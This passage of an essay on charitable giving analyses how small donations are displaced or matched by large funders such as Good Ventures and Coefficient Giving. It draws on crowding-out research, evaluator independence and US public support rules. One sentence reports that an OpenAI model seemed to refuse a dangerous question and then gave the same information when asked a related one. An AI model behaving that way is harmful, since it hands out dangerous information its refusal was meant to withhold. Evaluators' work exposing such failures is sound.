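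GiveWell mainly worried about how other donors would respond if Good Ventures filled every funding gap at the charities GiveWell recommended. GiveWell would have had to stop recommending those charities to the public, and they might have lost tens of millions of dollars from individuals. Karnofsky later explained that Good Ventures' money would have done slightly more good if it had funded the charities fully, but the displaced donors' money would have done less good elsewhere. He guessed that the loss would have been larger than the gain.

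The guess is plausible for a charity only slightly better than the foundation's alternatives. Suppose a dollar does 10 units of good at a top charity, 9 as Good Ventures' last dollar, and 3 wherever a displaced donor would send it. If Good Ventures closes a gap that nobody else would have closed, the net gain is 1 unit per dollar. If it closes a gap that a small donor would have closed, its dollar does 1 unit more good but the donor's does 7 less, for a net loss of 6. Splitting is therefore better if small donors would supply more than one in seven of the dollars Good Ventures leaves out.

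These numbers depend heavily on valuing the displaced donors' fallback at 3. If Good Ventures had filled the gaps, GiveWell could have recommended the next-best charities, and donors who trusted its research might have followed. If the fallback were worth 8, splitting would be the better choice only if small donors supplied more than half of the missing dollars. Splitting is hardest to justify when displaced donors are good at finding other things to fund.

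The 50% rule lasted a year. Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and giving now vs later (2016 update)* (2016) describes the 2015 approach, which combined the cash benchmark with an annual budget of 5% of available capital. From 2016, Good Ventures based its budget for the top charities on its total giving and priorities, regardless of the size of their funding gaps. Open Philanthropy now tentatively guessed that its last dollar would do more good than a gift to the top charities, and recommended that Good Ventures give them no more than $50 million that year.

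For a small donor, this was the second rule in the table at the start, with an *f* of 0. GiveWell estimated that it had left more than $100 million of very strong opportunities unfilled in 2016, partly because it had come to expect less funding from Good Ventures.

### Hoffman's objections

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Benjamin Hoffman asked why a foundation that planned to give away about ten billion dollars wouldn't pay for the charities its advisers liked best. He argued that Open Philanthropy should have funded the top charities fully unless it thought its last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to them, in which case he saw no reason for it to fund them at all.

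Karnofsky gives a fairly good explanation of why a foundation might want a charity's funding gap closed but prefer that someone else close it. The foundation's next-best use of the money may be nearly as good, while the other donor's is much worse. In 2015, Open Philanthropy fully funded the gaps it considered a much better use of money than its last dollar of giving, and split the rest with other donors.

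Hoffman also thought 50% was too low for a foundation as rich as Good Ventures, and that its fair share was probably more than 80%. Karnofsky replied that he expected individual giving to grow, and that it would grow less if Good Ventures filled every gap. A share based on what individuals already gave would also have rewarded them for giving little, because Good Ventures would then have paid more. Both points support a share below 80%, but not 50% in particular. GiveWell admitted it chose 50% largely to avoid seeming to adjust the figure to other people's gifts.

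Hoffman disliked treating small donors as strategic opponents because, as far as he could see, they weren't withholding money to make Good Ventures pay. GiveWell had put a similar question to S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali thought that filling the remaining gaps might cause no trouble for a couple of years, but that donors would eventually notice that their gifts didn't matter. He said that people in laboratory games similarly respond slowly to a change in incentives and then move towards what theory predicts. If Ali was right, the absence of strategic donors in 2015 was only weak evidence that a gap-filling policy would be safe.

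Another of Hoffman's complaints is harder to answer. He argued that by filling only part of each charity's funding gap, Good Ventures gave people the impression that it considered the charities among its best options and that it couldn't afford to fund them fully. He thought it very unlikely that both were true, and he wanted GiveWell to offer refunds to donors who felt misled. GiveWell had published its reasoning, and a careful reader could see that Good Ventures was choosing not to fund the charities fully. Someone who saw only a recommended charity with an unfilled funding gap could easily have missed this.

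Hoffman believed that the worst crowding out was of people's attention. He knew of several cases in which people were reluctant to look into a possible grant because they feared interfering with Open Philanthropy. A lower *f* doesn't solve that problem, since donors don't give to projects that nobody has investigated. He asked Open Philanthropy to list the investigations it was planning, running or had dropped, and the areas it had rejected because they weren't limited by funding. Such a list would still help donors look for projects that a large funder has missed.

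### Ali's compromise

Ali had not heard of splitting before GiveWell described it, but he considered it defensible. GiveWell acted first and told everyone what it had done, so individual donors had a clear target and nobody had to negotiate with thousands of people. He was less keen on matching because it would have tied Good Ventures' spending to other people's preferences, and because economists hadn't settled whether donors respond to a match by giving less themselves.

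The conversation also produced a compromise in which Good Ventures would pay half of each gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then fill part of what remained. The value of *f* depends on how it sets that second payment. Suppose the gap is $1 million and Good Ventures has paid its $500,000. If it then fills half of whatever is missing, a $10,000 gift reduces the second payment by $5,000, and *f* is 0.5. If it instead makes sure that the charity has at least $800,000, *f* is 1 until individuals have given $300,000 and 0 after that. Under this second rule, an early donor can't tell which value will apply, because they don't know whether individual gifts will pass $300,000.

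These are GiveWell's notes of an informal talk, and Ali said he knew of no research on this exact problem. Economists who design such systems mostly worry about private information and assume the designer can tell people how to behave.

### The $1 billion commitment

Good Ventures held back in 2015 partly to leave room for others. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving did the opposite and raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. It hoped that spending early would help charities grow enough to absorb the money it expected other funders to bring later. The commitment roughly equals GiveWell's whole forecast for the year, so neither the 50% share nor Hoffman's 80% fits this case.

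Coefficient Giving told other donors that an extra dollar given through GiveWell would do less good than in the past couple of years. It called some reluctance to give for that reason "perfectly rational", but thought donors would be wrong to give this too much weight.

The marginal value of funding can fall without any displacement. When GiveWell lowered its funding bar, the value of the last $10,000 it would spend fell from the equivalent of $80,000 in cash transfers to $60,000. This 25% drop would have happened even if *f* had been 0.

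Displacement can also happen, because Coefficient equalises marginal returns between GiveWell's recommendations and the rest of its global health work. When other people give to GiveWell's recommendations, they use up some of the best opportunities, which gives Coefficient a reason to move a little of its own money elsewhere. How much it moves depends on how fast the value of extra money falls in each place. If that value falls half as fast at GiveWell as in Coefficient's other programmes, Coefficient restores the balance by moving an amount equal to a third of the gift, so *f* is one third. Coefficient believes that value falls more slowly at GiveWell, partly because GiveWell has more funders of its own.

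The donor would lose little. Coefficient put its new bar at roughly 4.5 in GiveWell's units, compared with GiveWell's 6. If *f* is one third and all the freed money is spent in time, the value formula gives 5.5. Any such shift would probably come in a later year's allocation, since Coefficient has already announced the figure for 2026.

In the discussion of *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), one commenter suggested that everyone else could now fund other global health work and return to GiveWell the following year if it needed them. Another objected that this assumed GiveWell would grant a fixed total, however much it received. A new gift adds to the total if GiveWell can find more good grants when it has more money, but it will probably go unspent until the next year if GiveWell's researchers have no spare capacity. GiveWell said that rapidly expanding its research capacity was one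 of its two main goals for 2026, which suggests that capacity does limit its grantmaking for now.

### What Coefficient does in catastrophic risk

Some donors believed that Open Philanthropy would never provide more than half of an organisation's money. Under such a rule, each dollar they gave would allow Open Philanthropy to give another. Karnofsky denied that the rule existed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021. He said that Open Philanthropy was only nervous about going above half, already did so for many organisations connected to effective altruism, and sometimes provided 95%. He worried about dependence on one funder because it weakens an organisation's accountability and freedom.

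He still thought that outside gifts attracted some extra money, though less than a dollar for each dollar donated. That puts *f* between 0 and −1 for the groups he had in mind. This was his impression, which he gave no figures to support, and he also wanted more people to donate.

According to Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy staff sometimes estimated how much money from all longtermist donors might be available to a group, worked out Open Philanthropy's share of that pool, and paid the same share of the group's budget. That share was often about two thirds. One small gift barely changes such an estimate, so *f* should be close to 0 if staff apply the share to a planned budget. If they apply a two-thirds share to whatever the group raises, each outside dollar brings two more from Open Philanthropy, and *f* is −2.

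Under this method, using Manifund's list of AI safety funders, Coefficient would pay about $6.2 million of a $10 million budget in 2026, down from $7.6 million in 2025. Coefficient's actual share of any one group's budget could be quite different, because some funders on the list would never consider that group.

Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a current formula for AI or biosecurity. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) said Coefficient wanted the field to depend less on any single funder, including Coefficient itself. It also invited proposals for new funds and said Coefficient would favour those that could eventually absorb $100 million or more from other donors. This policy is meant to attract outside money, but it applies to global health and wellbeing.

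For AI, the best current guide is Muehlhauser's list of reasons why groups that Coefficient likes still have gaps. Each reason implies a different *f*:

- If Coefficient considers a group's extra plans below its bar, it won't pay for them, and *f* is close to 0.
- If the group is trying to find a wider range of funders, *f* may be 0 or negative, because Coefficient has less reason to deduct money that it wants the group to raise.
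- If the group is waiting in Coefficient's queue, or has found new uses for money since its last grant, Coefficient may well have paid later. Then *f* could be near 1, and the gift mainly lets the work start sooner.

Muehlhauser also wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that his colleagues were spending more of their time creating organisations. They look for something missing in the field, recruit a founder and help the new group start quickly. A funder that does this presumably means to cover the group's budget, so early gifts to these groups probably have a high *f*.

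Open Philanthropy has also tried matching in this field. *EA Funds organisational update* discusses a match for EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had been paying all of EA Funds' operating costs. When a reader asked in the comments who would pay them now, the reply put them at about $700,000 a year and mentioned private donors, a separate fundraiser or a charge on the individual funds as possible sources. A match can therefore make *f* look negative for a donation to the grant budget while the same funder withdraws money from another part of the organisation.

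One reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the post's reasons applied to each applicant. The fund could then avoid paying for work that Coefficient was about to support. But Coefficient would have to trust the fund not to leave it to pay for every project it had said it was willing to fund, which is the problem Alice and Bob had.

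## What studies of crowding out found

Economists have studied displacement for decades under the name crowding out. They have mostly examined whether people give less to a charity after the government or a rich donor has given to it. A donor worried about funging wants to know the opposite, whether a rich donor gives less after small donors have given. The research is still relevant because it shows what makes one giver respond to another.

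### Two donors who care only about the total

In the classic model, donors care how much money a charity has and how much they have left for themselves, but not who gave what. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) traces this model to 1980s work by Warr, by Roberts, and by Bergstrom, Blume and Varian.

Suppose Carol and Dan have $300 each and support the same food bank. Each person's satisfaction is the money they keep multiplied by the food bank's income, so each wants to keep as much as the food bank receives. If they give $100 each, the food bank receives $200 and each of them keeps $200, so neither wants to change their donation.

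Then the government taxes them $30 each and gives the $60 to the food bank. Carol and Dan both cut their gifts by $30, so the food bank still receives $200. Moving money between the donors doesn't change the total either. If Dan loses $30 and Carol gains it, Carol gives $130, Dan gives $70, and the food bank still receives $200.

Real donors don't behave like this. Around 1990, the economist James Andreoni proposed that this is because people also get a "warm glow" from giving, so a dollar from someone else is not a perfect substitute for their own. In the example, suppose Carol and Dan count each dollar of their own gift twice, once because the food bank has it and once because they gave it. The table shows how much they give in both versions of the model. It also includes a $60 grant from an outside foundation, which costs them nothing.

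| | Each donor gives | Food bank's income | Share of the grant displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total matters, no grant | $100 | $200 | |
| Only the total matters, $60 from taxes | $70 | $200 | 100% |
| Only the total matters, $60 from a foundation | $80 | $220 | 67% |
| Warm glow, no grant | $120 | $240 | |
| Warm glow, $60 from taxes | $96 | $252 | 80% |
| Warm glow, $60 from a foundation | $108 | $276 | 40% |

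The foundation's money displaces less giving than the tax money because the donors don't pay for it. The gift leaves them better off, and they spend part of that gain on the food bank. So even donors with no warm glow don't fully offset a gift from outside.

### What happens after a government grant

In *Government support and charitable donations* (2016), Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates showed private giving falling as government support rose, and one-third showed it rising. The results differed greatly by method, with an extra dollar from the government associated with an average fall of $0.64 in private donations in experiments and an average rise of $0.06 in other data.

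One likely reason for the gap is that participants in an experiment know how much the other party has given, while ordinary donors often don't and so can't respond to it. Andreoni and Payne point out that American charities disclose government grants in their tax filings, but perhaps only after donors have made their decisions.

Crowding out can also be hard to detect in data from outside the laboratory. After a hurricane, both the government and the public give more to relief charities, so grants and donations rise together even if each grant leads some donors to give less. In 1998, Abigail Payne tried to remove this bias by using only the changes in grants that she could predict from a state's overall payments to individuals. Her estimate of crowding out rose from about zero to about 50%.

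The average of $0.06 is therefore probably too favourable, but $0.64 may not be right for donors who know less than laboratory participants. De Wit and Bekkers found that studies of subsidies to organisations were less likely to show crowding out than studies of direct government spending. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, a later paper by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, examined four theories of why the results vary so much and concluded that none explained the evidence well enough. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reaches a firmer conclusion, finding little evidence that government spending crowds out gifts of time or money.

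### Charities that stop asking

Andreoni and Payne used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities, mostly in social services such as housing, food and employment. They found that a $1,000 government grant reduced private donations by $727, but donors were not the main cause of the drop.

They then separated the donors' response from the charity's. With fundraising held constant, a $1,000 grant would have raised donations by $45. But after getting the grant, the average charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which reduced donations by $772. Counting the $137 it saved, the charity ended up $410 better off.

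The split depends on which charities the study includes. In some versions of the analysis, donors who lose interest account for up to 30% of the crowding out. The sample also leaves out charities that never reported fundraising costs and so had none to cut. A small research group funded by two or three foundation grants may have no fundraising campaign to stop.

Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, gives a reason why a charity would give up such profitable fundraising. Many charities set a target for the year and more or less stop asking when they reach it, even though another dollar spent on fundraising would bring in several more. This could matter to a small donor too. If a charity will stop fundraising once it has the $500,000 it needs, an unexpected $1,000 gift just means it raises $1,000 less from others. The displacement share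 is then 1, even without any action by a large funder. A donor can check for this by asking what the charity would do if it beat its target.

Canadian data show which sources of giving shrink after a government grant. In an early version of the research, *Crowding-Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* (2011), Andreoni and Payne studied more than 6,000 charities. Grants left gifts from individuals largely unchanged, but charities received less from special fundraising activities and from other charities and foundations. In a larger sample of more than 13,000 charities, overall crowding out was nearly 100%, though people who gave directly gave a little more after a grant.

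Foundations usually know more about a charity's income than individuals do, so their giving may have fallen because they noticed the government grants and moved their money elsewhere. It may also have fallen because some charities no longer needed to apply. The published summary doesn't separate these explanations.

Britain's National Lottery provides a cleaner comparison, because some charities narrowly missed out on a grant. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied over 5,000 applications for grants of more than £60,000, made between 2002 and 2005. They compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed after the decision. Grants did not simply replace other income, and they seemed to attract more of it to charities with incomes below £1 million a year. The gain in income lasted well beyond the year of the award. Most applicants wanted money for a distinct new activity,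 so the result may not apply to a grant that covers next year's salaries.

### Large gifts that attract small ones

A large gift can make other people more willing to give, especially if a project is useless until it raises a minimum amount. In Andreoni's theory, if a building needs $1 million and no single donor can pay for it, everyone may sensibly give nothing, because each expects the others to do the same. A big early gift makes it believable that the building will be built.

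In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested this with a real fundraising campaign at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 households that had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help pay for a different $3,000 computer for a new environmental policy centre. The letters said that the university already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money. For half of the groups, the letters also promised a refund if the group's campaign fell short.

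| Money already raised | Households that gave | Average gift | Total given by 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

People gave more than five times as much when most of the money was already there. With 67% already raised, both groups gave well over the $1,000 that the letters asked for. The refund promise increased giving by only about 21%. Donors who cared only about filling the gap would not have given the most when the gap was smallest.

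The Bavarian State Opera's appeal had no such threshold, because its project for disadvantaged children could grow with every euro. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, randomly divided 14,000 opera-goers into four groups. Some received an ordinary request. Others learned that an anonymous donor had promised €60,000, either as an outright gift or to match their donations.

| What the letter offered | Average donation | Average received, with any match |
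|---|---|---|
| No lead donor | €74.30 | €74.30 |
| A lead gift of €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| A match of 50 cents per euro | €101 | €151 |
| A match of one euro per euro | €92.30 | €185 |

The share of people who gave varied little, from 3.5% to 4.2%. Donors gave most when the €60,000 was a plain gift. Those offered the full match gave about 30% less, presumably because a smaller donation now bought as much for the children. Ali thought economists had not settled whether people give less themselves when their donations are matched. In the opera study they did, compared with people who knew of the €60,000 but were offered no match.

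The answer may be different for poorer donors. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, Huck's summary of this research, describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan in which matching raised giving by 37%. It attributes the increase to donors with little money being much more sensitive to the price of doing good.

The identity of the large donor can also matter. Karlan and List (2012), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?*, worked with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build farms and businesses, to send letters to 61,483 people who had never given to it. Every letter offered a two-for-one match, but only half named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source. Naming it raised income per letter from $0.34 to $0.49 over three months, and the share of people who gave from 0.8% to 1.1%.

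The name helped only with people who had previously supported a poverty charity. Karlan and List took this to mean that those people knew the foundation's work and trusted its judgement of TechnoServe. The difference also continued after the match ended, and a wish to copy a famous billionaire might not explain that. In a second experiment, with 52,988 past donors, letters that mentioned a Gates match brought in $0.28 each, compared with $0.15 for letters that offered no match. In a 2020 revision of the paper, Karlan and List claimed only that the results were "consistent with" a signal of quality.

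These results should make a research group less worried that a large grant will drive away its other supporters. But the opera's letter said that €60,000 was not enough, and its readers had probably never heard of funging. Donors who study a group's room for more funding could easily take the same announcement as a reason to give elsewhere.

### When the small gift comes first

None of these experiments tested how a foundation responds when a charity receives a few small donations. Direct evidence seems to be missing and would be hard to collect. Suppose grants to similar groups differ by about $200,000 for reasons unrelated to small gifts. Detecting a $1,000 cut would then require following hundreds of thousands of groups, far more than exist. GiveWell's response to the planned $1 million gift to SCI is a rare documented case, but that donor was large and had told GiveWell in advance.

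The classic model does make a prediction if the foundation takes the place of Carol or Dan. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion a year, wants one group to have 1% of it, and treats other people's gifts to the group as its own money. It gives the group $10 million. Then someone donates $1,000. The foundation counts this as $1,000 more in its total and wants the group to have only 1% of the increase, or $10. So it cuts its grant by $990 and spends that money on everything else it supports. The displacement share is 0.99, and it gets closer to 1 as the group becomes a smaller part of the foundation's budget.

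Few foundations would do that calculation, and some of their rules for sizing grants ignore small gifts. But there are reasons to expect foundations to fit the model better than opera-goers do. Their staff usually ask for a budget and a list of other income before deciding, so they know more than most donors in the field studies. They are also giving away someone else's money, and may get less of a warm glow from giving it. A foundation with its own researchers probably learns little about a group's quality from one stranger's $1,000, so the attraction that Karlan and List found is unlikely to be as strong when a small donor gives first and a foundation decides whether to follow.

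A donor shouldn't use $0.64 or $0.727 as the displacement share in the formula, because both figures measure how other people reacted to a different kind of money.

### One charity's experience

Charities' reports about their own fundraising are only anecdotal, but they at least address whether small gifts displace larger funders' money. A donor who especially wanted to support reforms that reduce animals' suffering once asked online how much of a $1,000 gift to Legal Impact for Chickens other funders would offset by giving less. If a pooled animal welfare fund gave the charity $1,000 less as a result, that money would go to the fund's whole range of grants, which the donor thought might be only a third to a half as good.

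Someone from the charity replied that they hadn't noticed much funging in about two years of building it up. Usually, the more money they raised, the easier it was to raise more. Many grantmakers seemed to want a charity with a wide range of donors, so the charity sometimes boasted about how many it had. They had also heard that certain large funders, including at least one in effective altruism and at least one outside it, preferred groups that had already raised some minimum amount elsewhere.

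The one exception was a grantmaker outside effective altruism that refused the charity a small grant, partly because the charity had already raised too much. The writer thought that larger gifts, which came partly because of earlier ones, easily made up for this.

A young, fast-growing charity will see its small donations and its grants rise together whether or not one causes the other, and it can't know what grant it would have received without the donations. The donor and the charity both suspected that the pattern might be limited to new organisations, which still have to prove themselves. The refusal is easier to interpret because the grantmaker gave a reason. If a funder strictly limits how much money an applicant may already have, a $1,000 gift that takes a charity over the limit could cost it a much larger grant.

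## Organisations that need money from many sources

Legal Impact for Chickens boasted to grantmakers about how many donors it had. Some groups working on catastrophic risk have stronger reasons to want many donors. People may not believe an evaluator that depends on money from the company it evaluates. A group may also collapse if one foundation pays most of its salaries and then loses interest, and US tax law can penalise a charity that gets too much of its money from too few people. In each case, a dollar from an individual might help in a way that another dollar from the main funder can't.

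### Money from the companies under review

METR is a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of the leading ones. It does use a lot of free access to the companies' models.

METR's rule used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

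It is less clear whether METR could take money from the OpenAI Foundation, because METR's published rule doesn't mention the foundation. The foundation is legally separate from the OpenAI company, but its endowment is a stake of about 25% in the company, and their boards are almost identical. METR would probably refuse a grant because it could hardly call the money independent, but that is a guess about how it would apply its rule.

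SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, accepted $17.2 million from the foundation in 2026 for a system that detects outbreaks. A separate division of SecureBio evaluates OpenAI's models, and the staff member who negotiated the grant argued that the two had stayed independent. While the application was pending, the evaluation team reported that a new OpenAI model would appear to refuse a dangerous question and then give the same information when asked a closely related one. OpenAI had paid for that evaluation, which is common in the field and a closer tie than the grant. The staff member still worried that evaluators might slowly become more lenient without anyone asking them to.

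Money can damage an evaluator's reputation even if it doesn't change the evaluator's judgement. Epoch built a mathematics test called FrontierMath with OpenAI's support and revealed this only in December 2024. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that some people in the field alleged impropriety. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch promises to disclose corporate research sponsorship and looks for projects where it keeps full editorial control. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, refuses all corporate donors, including the companies it wants to hold accountable, according to a statement that Longterm Wiki quotes.

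Institutions can also provide independent money. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several pooled funds. Two months after the criticism of FrontierMath, Coefficient Giving paid Epoch $70,000 to improve the test. Epoch needed only one funder with no stake in the results, although seventy people giving $1,000 each could also have paid for the work.

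METR already turns down company money, so a small gift makes it slightly bigger but not more independent. Donations to a group that does take company money make it more independent only when they add up to enough for the group to refuse a contract.

One reader of Barnes's appeal doubted that METR was the best choice for individual donors. METR had already won a large grant through the Audacious Project, which brings wealthy donors together around big proposals, so it could probably raise more from people outside effective altruism. The reader thought that those people would otherwise spend their money on much less useful things, so a gift that displaces it loses most of its value. (The reader also suspected that groups that can't offer donors a tax deduction were more neglected.)

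METR may also have trouble using more money. Barnes had written that recruiting was its main constraint and that fundraising limited recruiting because AI companies pay so much. In September 2026, she said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Higher salaries might help, but an extra $1,000 could easily go unspent for a while.

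The need for independent money could grow across the field. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled who would pay for them. If the companies pay, evaluators that want to refuse their money will need another source. Even an evaluator that takes no company money still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models, which donations can't buy.

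### Losing the largest donor

Even a well-known group can depend heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving has provided about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in gifts for which Epoch's list of funders gives a figure, or about 95%. Its share of Epoch's total income is lower, because the list leaves out gifts below $70,000 and payments for contract work. But SFF, another of Epoch's funders, now draws partly on Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, which also funds Coefficient Giving.

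Abraham Rowe wrote in *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* that groups connected to effective altruism often get more than 95% of their budgets from one, two or three donors. Rowe had founded Utility Farm, a tiny group that later became part of Wild Animal Initiative, and then worked at an organisation with about a hundred times Utility Farm's revenue but only two to four times as many small donors. He had felt safer at Utility Farm because it had about fifty supporters, and losing the biggest would have been a disappointment but not a catastrophe.

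Suppose a more dependent group spends $2 million a year, gets $1.6 million of that from a foundation and $400,000 from small donors, and has $1 million in savings. If the foundation leaves and the group keeps all its staff, its savings will run out in seven and a half months. An extra $1,000 in savings would make them last five and a half hours longer. If the group instead cuts its spending to match its remaining income, it can keep about a fifth of its staff for as long as the small donors stay.

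Large funders can disappear, sometimes without warning. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, groups lost grants that its founders' charity had promised them, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders* says that other funders partly filled the gap. This only partly supports the argument that groups need small donors as insurance, since another large funder may step in first. But in nuclear risk, other funders never fully replaced the MacArthur Foundation's money.

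Utility Farm is also an imperfect model for today's groups. Rowe was spending about $300 a month of his own money on it when a gift of around $500 let it buy supplies and hire a contractor for the first time. It could hire staff after a fundraiser brought in several gifts of a few thousand dollars and one of $20,000, and a $40,000 grant followed. A commenter pointed out that $75,000 would no longer cover one person's salary at most groups connected to effective altruism. Fifty supporters giving $1,000 each could now keep a group's website running and perhaps pay a part-time employee.

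A donor who worries about this could also save money and give it to a group after its main funder has left. *f* should then be close to 0, at least for that funder, and each dollar is worth more to a group that is about to lay off staff. The donor would have to find out why the funder left. FTX's collapse was not evidence about the quality of its grantees' work, but a foundation that reviewed a group's work for months before dropping it may have had good reasons.

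### The public support test

US law divides 501(c)(3) charities into public charities and private foundations, and treats public charities more generously. Most research groups want to be public charities, and many qualify by showing that enough of their money comes from the public.

The US Internal Revenue Service's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes two versions of the public support test. Under the one that usually matters for a group that relies on donations, at least a third of the group's support over five years, including the current year, must come from the public. Government grants count as public support.

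A single rich donor can't satisfy the test, because the law caps how much of each donor's money counts as public support. The Tax Adviser puts the cap at 2% of the charity's total support over the five years, and it applies to private foundations as well as people. Family members share one cap, according to StratusLIVE, a fundraising software company. Money above the cap still counts towards total support, so a large gift makes it harder for the charity to reach one-third.

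Over five years, the invented group receives $8 million from its foundation and $2 million from small donors. The table compares this with a case where small donors give twice as much. No small donor exceeds the cap.

| | $2M from small donors | $4M from small donors |
|---|---|---|
| Total support, with the foundation's $8M | $10M | $12M |
| Most that counts from any one donor (2%) | $200,000 | $240,000 |
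| Public support | $2.2M | $4.24M |
| Public share | 22% | 35% |

The group fails in the first column and passes in the second. It needs about $3.65 million from small donors to reach one-third.

Under the rules in the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), a charity that passes the public support test in one year keeps its status for that year and the next. If it fails two years in a row, it risks becoming a private foundation from the start of the second year. It would then face extra restrictions, including on its investments, and the IRS warns that breaking them can lead to taxes on the directors as well as the foundation. Donors would also face a lower limit on how much they could deduct.

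A group with 22% public support may still pass, because there is an alternative test for charities with at least 10%. According to the law firm Rudman Winchell, such a charity must keep trying to attract new public or government money. The IRS also considers other facts, including how far the charity's public support exceeds 10%. The invented group would reach 10% with only about $700,000 from small donors over five years.

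The test is also often not a constraint because the 2% cap doesn't apply to grants from other publicly supported charities. These count in full unless the original donor earmarked the money for the recipient. If the foundation's $8 million had come through such a charity, and that charity had itself decided to make the grant, the group's public share would be 100%. The same usually applies to a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants, because a public charity runs the account and legally owns the money. A group that depends on this should still check with a tax adviser whether any of its grants count as earmarked.

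METR seems to have had little need of small gifts to pass the public support test in 2024. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* lists the sources of METR's grants that year as the Alignment Research Center, Founders Pledge and Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest grant was more than $4.5 million. This conclusion assumes that all three funders are publicly supported and didn't pass on earmarked money.

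The IRS doesn't apply the test during a charity's first five years, as long as the charity can reasonably expect to pass it later. A charity may be able to exclude a large, unexpected donation from the calculation as an "unusual grant", but a foundation's yearly renewal is unlikely to qualify.

A donor who wants to help a group pass the public support test should first check whether the group is close to the threshold. Schedule A of its annual tax return, Form 990, shows its public support percentage. For the hypothetical group, a $1,000 gift raises that percentage from 22% to about 22.008%.

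The gift could matter more to a group close to the one-third threshold. Suppose the invented group expects between $3.2 million and $4.2 million from small donors over the five years, with every figure in that range equally likely. An extra $1,000 then has about a one in a thousand chance of lifting the group over the threshold. If becoming a private foundation would cost it $300,000 in lost gifts and legal work, that chance is worth $300, a large bonus on a $1,000 gift. The real bonus would be smaller, because managers who foresaw the problem could look for grants from public charities or rely on the 10% alternative.

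### How many donors it takes

One person giving a few thousand dollars rarely changes a group's mix of donors, but a few hundred people giving that much can. The next table estimates how many such donors the invented group would need for several purposes, assuming that they give every year and that the foundation's $1.6 million stays the same unless the foundation stops giving.

| Purpose | Needed each year | Donors giving $1,000 | Donors giving $10,000 |
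|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 10% public support | $139,000 | 139 | 14 |
| Reach one-third public support | $730,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Keep half the staff if the foundation leaves | $1M | 1,000 | 100 |
| Reduce the foundation to half of the group's income | $1.6M | 1,600 | 160 |

The group already gets $400,000 from small donors, so if they give $1,000 each, it needs 330 more of them to reach one-third.

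Displacement makes this easier. If *f* is 1, the group's total income doesn't rise, but its dependence on the foundation falls faster. It would then need about 630 donors of $1,000 to reach one-third, and 1,000 to bring the foundation's share down to half. So even a fully displaced gift can help the recipient a little in a way that the value formula leaves out.

Finding and looking after these donors also costs money. Rowe compared three ways to raise $1 million. A group could get $850,000 from one donor and the rest from smaller ones, which is risky. It could get $25 from each of 40,000 people, which he thought impossible for most groups in effective altruism. Or it could get $10,000 from each of 100 people, which he considered fairly easy and much safer. Spending five minutes a year on each of 40,000 donors would take more than 3,300 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. A hundred donors might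 need only a few dozen emails and some calls.

The cost of $1,000 donors is harder to judge. If each takes up two hours of staff time a year at $60 an hour, serving them uses 12% of what they give. Recruiting them costs extra. Andreoni and Payne's results for American charities imply that an extra dollar of fundraising brought in between five and six dollars, but most of those charities provided social services, which are easier to explain to strangers than AI evaluation. If a research group raised money at the same rate, it would spend about $59,000 to find the 330 new donors it needs for the tax test. It might be able to pass the test with one successful application to a public charity instead.

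Rowe hoped for thousands more people giving between $1,000 and $25,000 a year. When he was a fundraiser for an animal shelter, he would spend a year courting one person for a minor gift. In effective altruism, he was struck that donors gave large shares of their incomes without wanting to be courted or celebrated. A $1,000 donor who gives every year, puts no conditions on the money and rarely needs a reply costs a group almost nothing to keep. METR has made small donations easier to handle by sending most donors to every.org, which collects their gifts and passes them on in batches. The platform charges METR nothing, though transaction fees come out of each donation.

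## Small, early and urgent grants

A foundation with a billion dollars to give can still turn down a good request for $20,000. Someone has to read the plan, talk to the applicant, call people who know the work, write up the case and arrange the payment. This takes almost as long for one researcher as for a team asking for $500,000.

### What it costs to look

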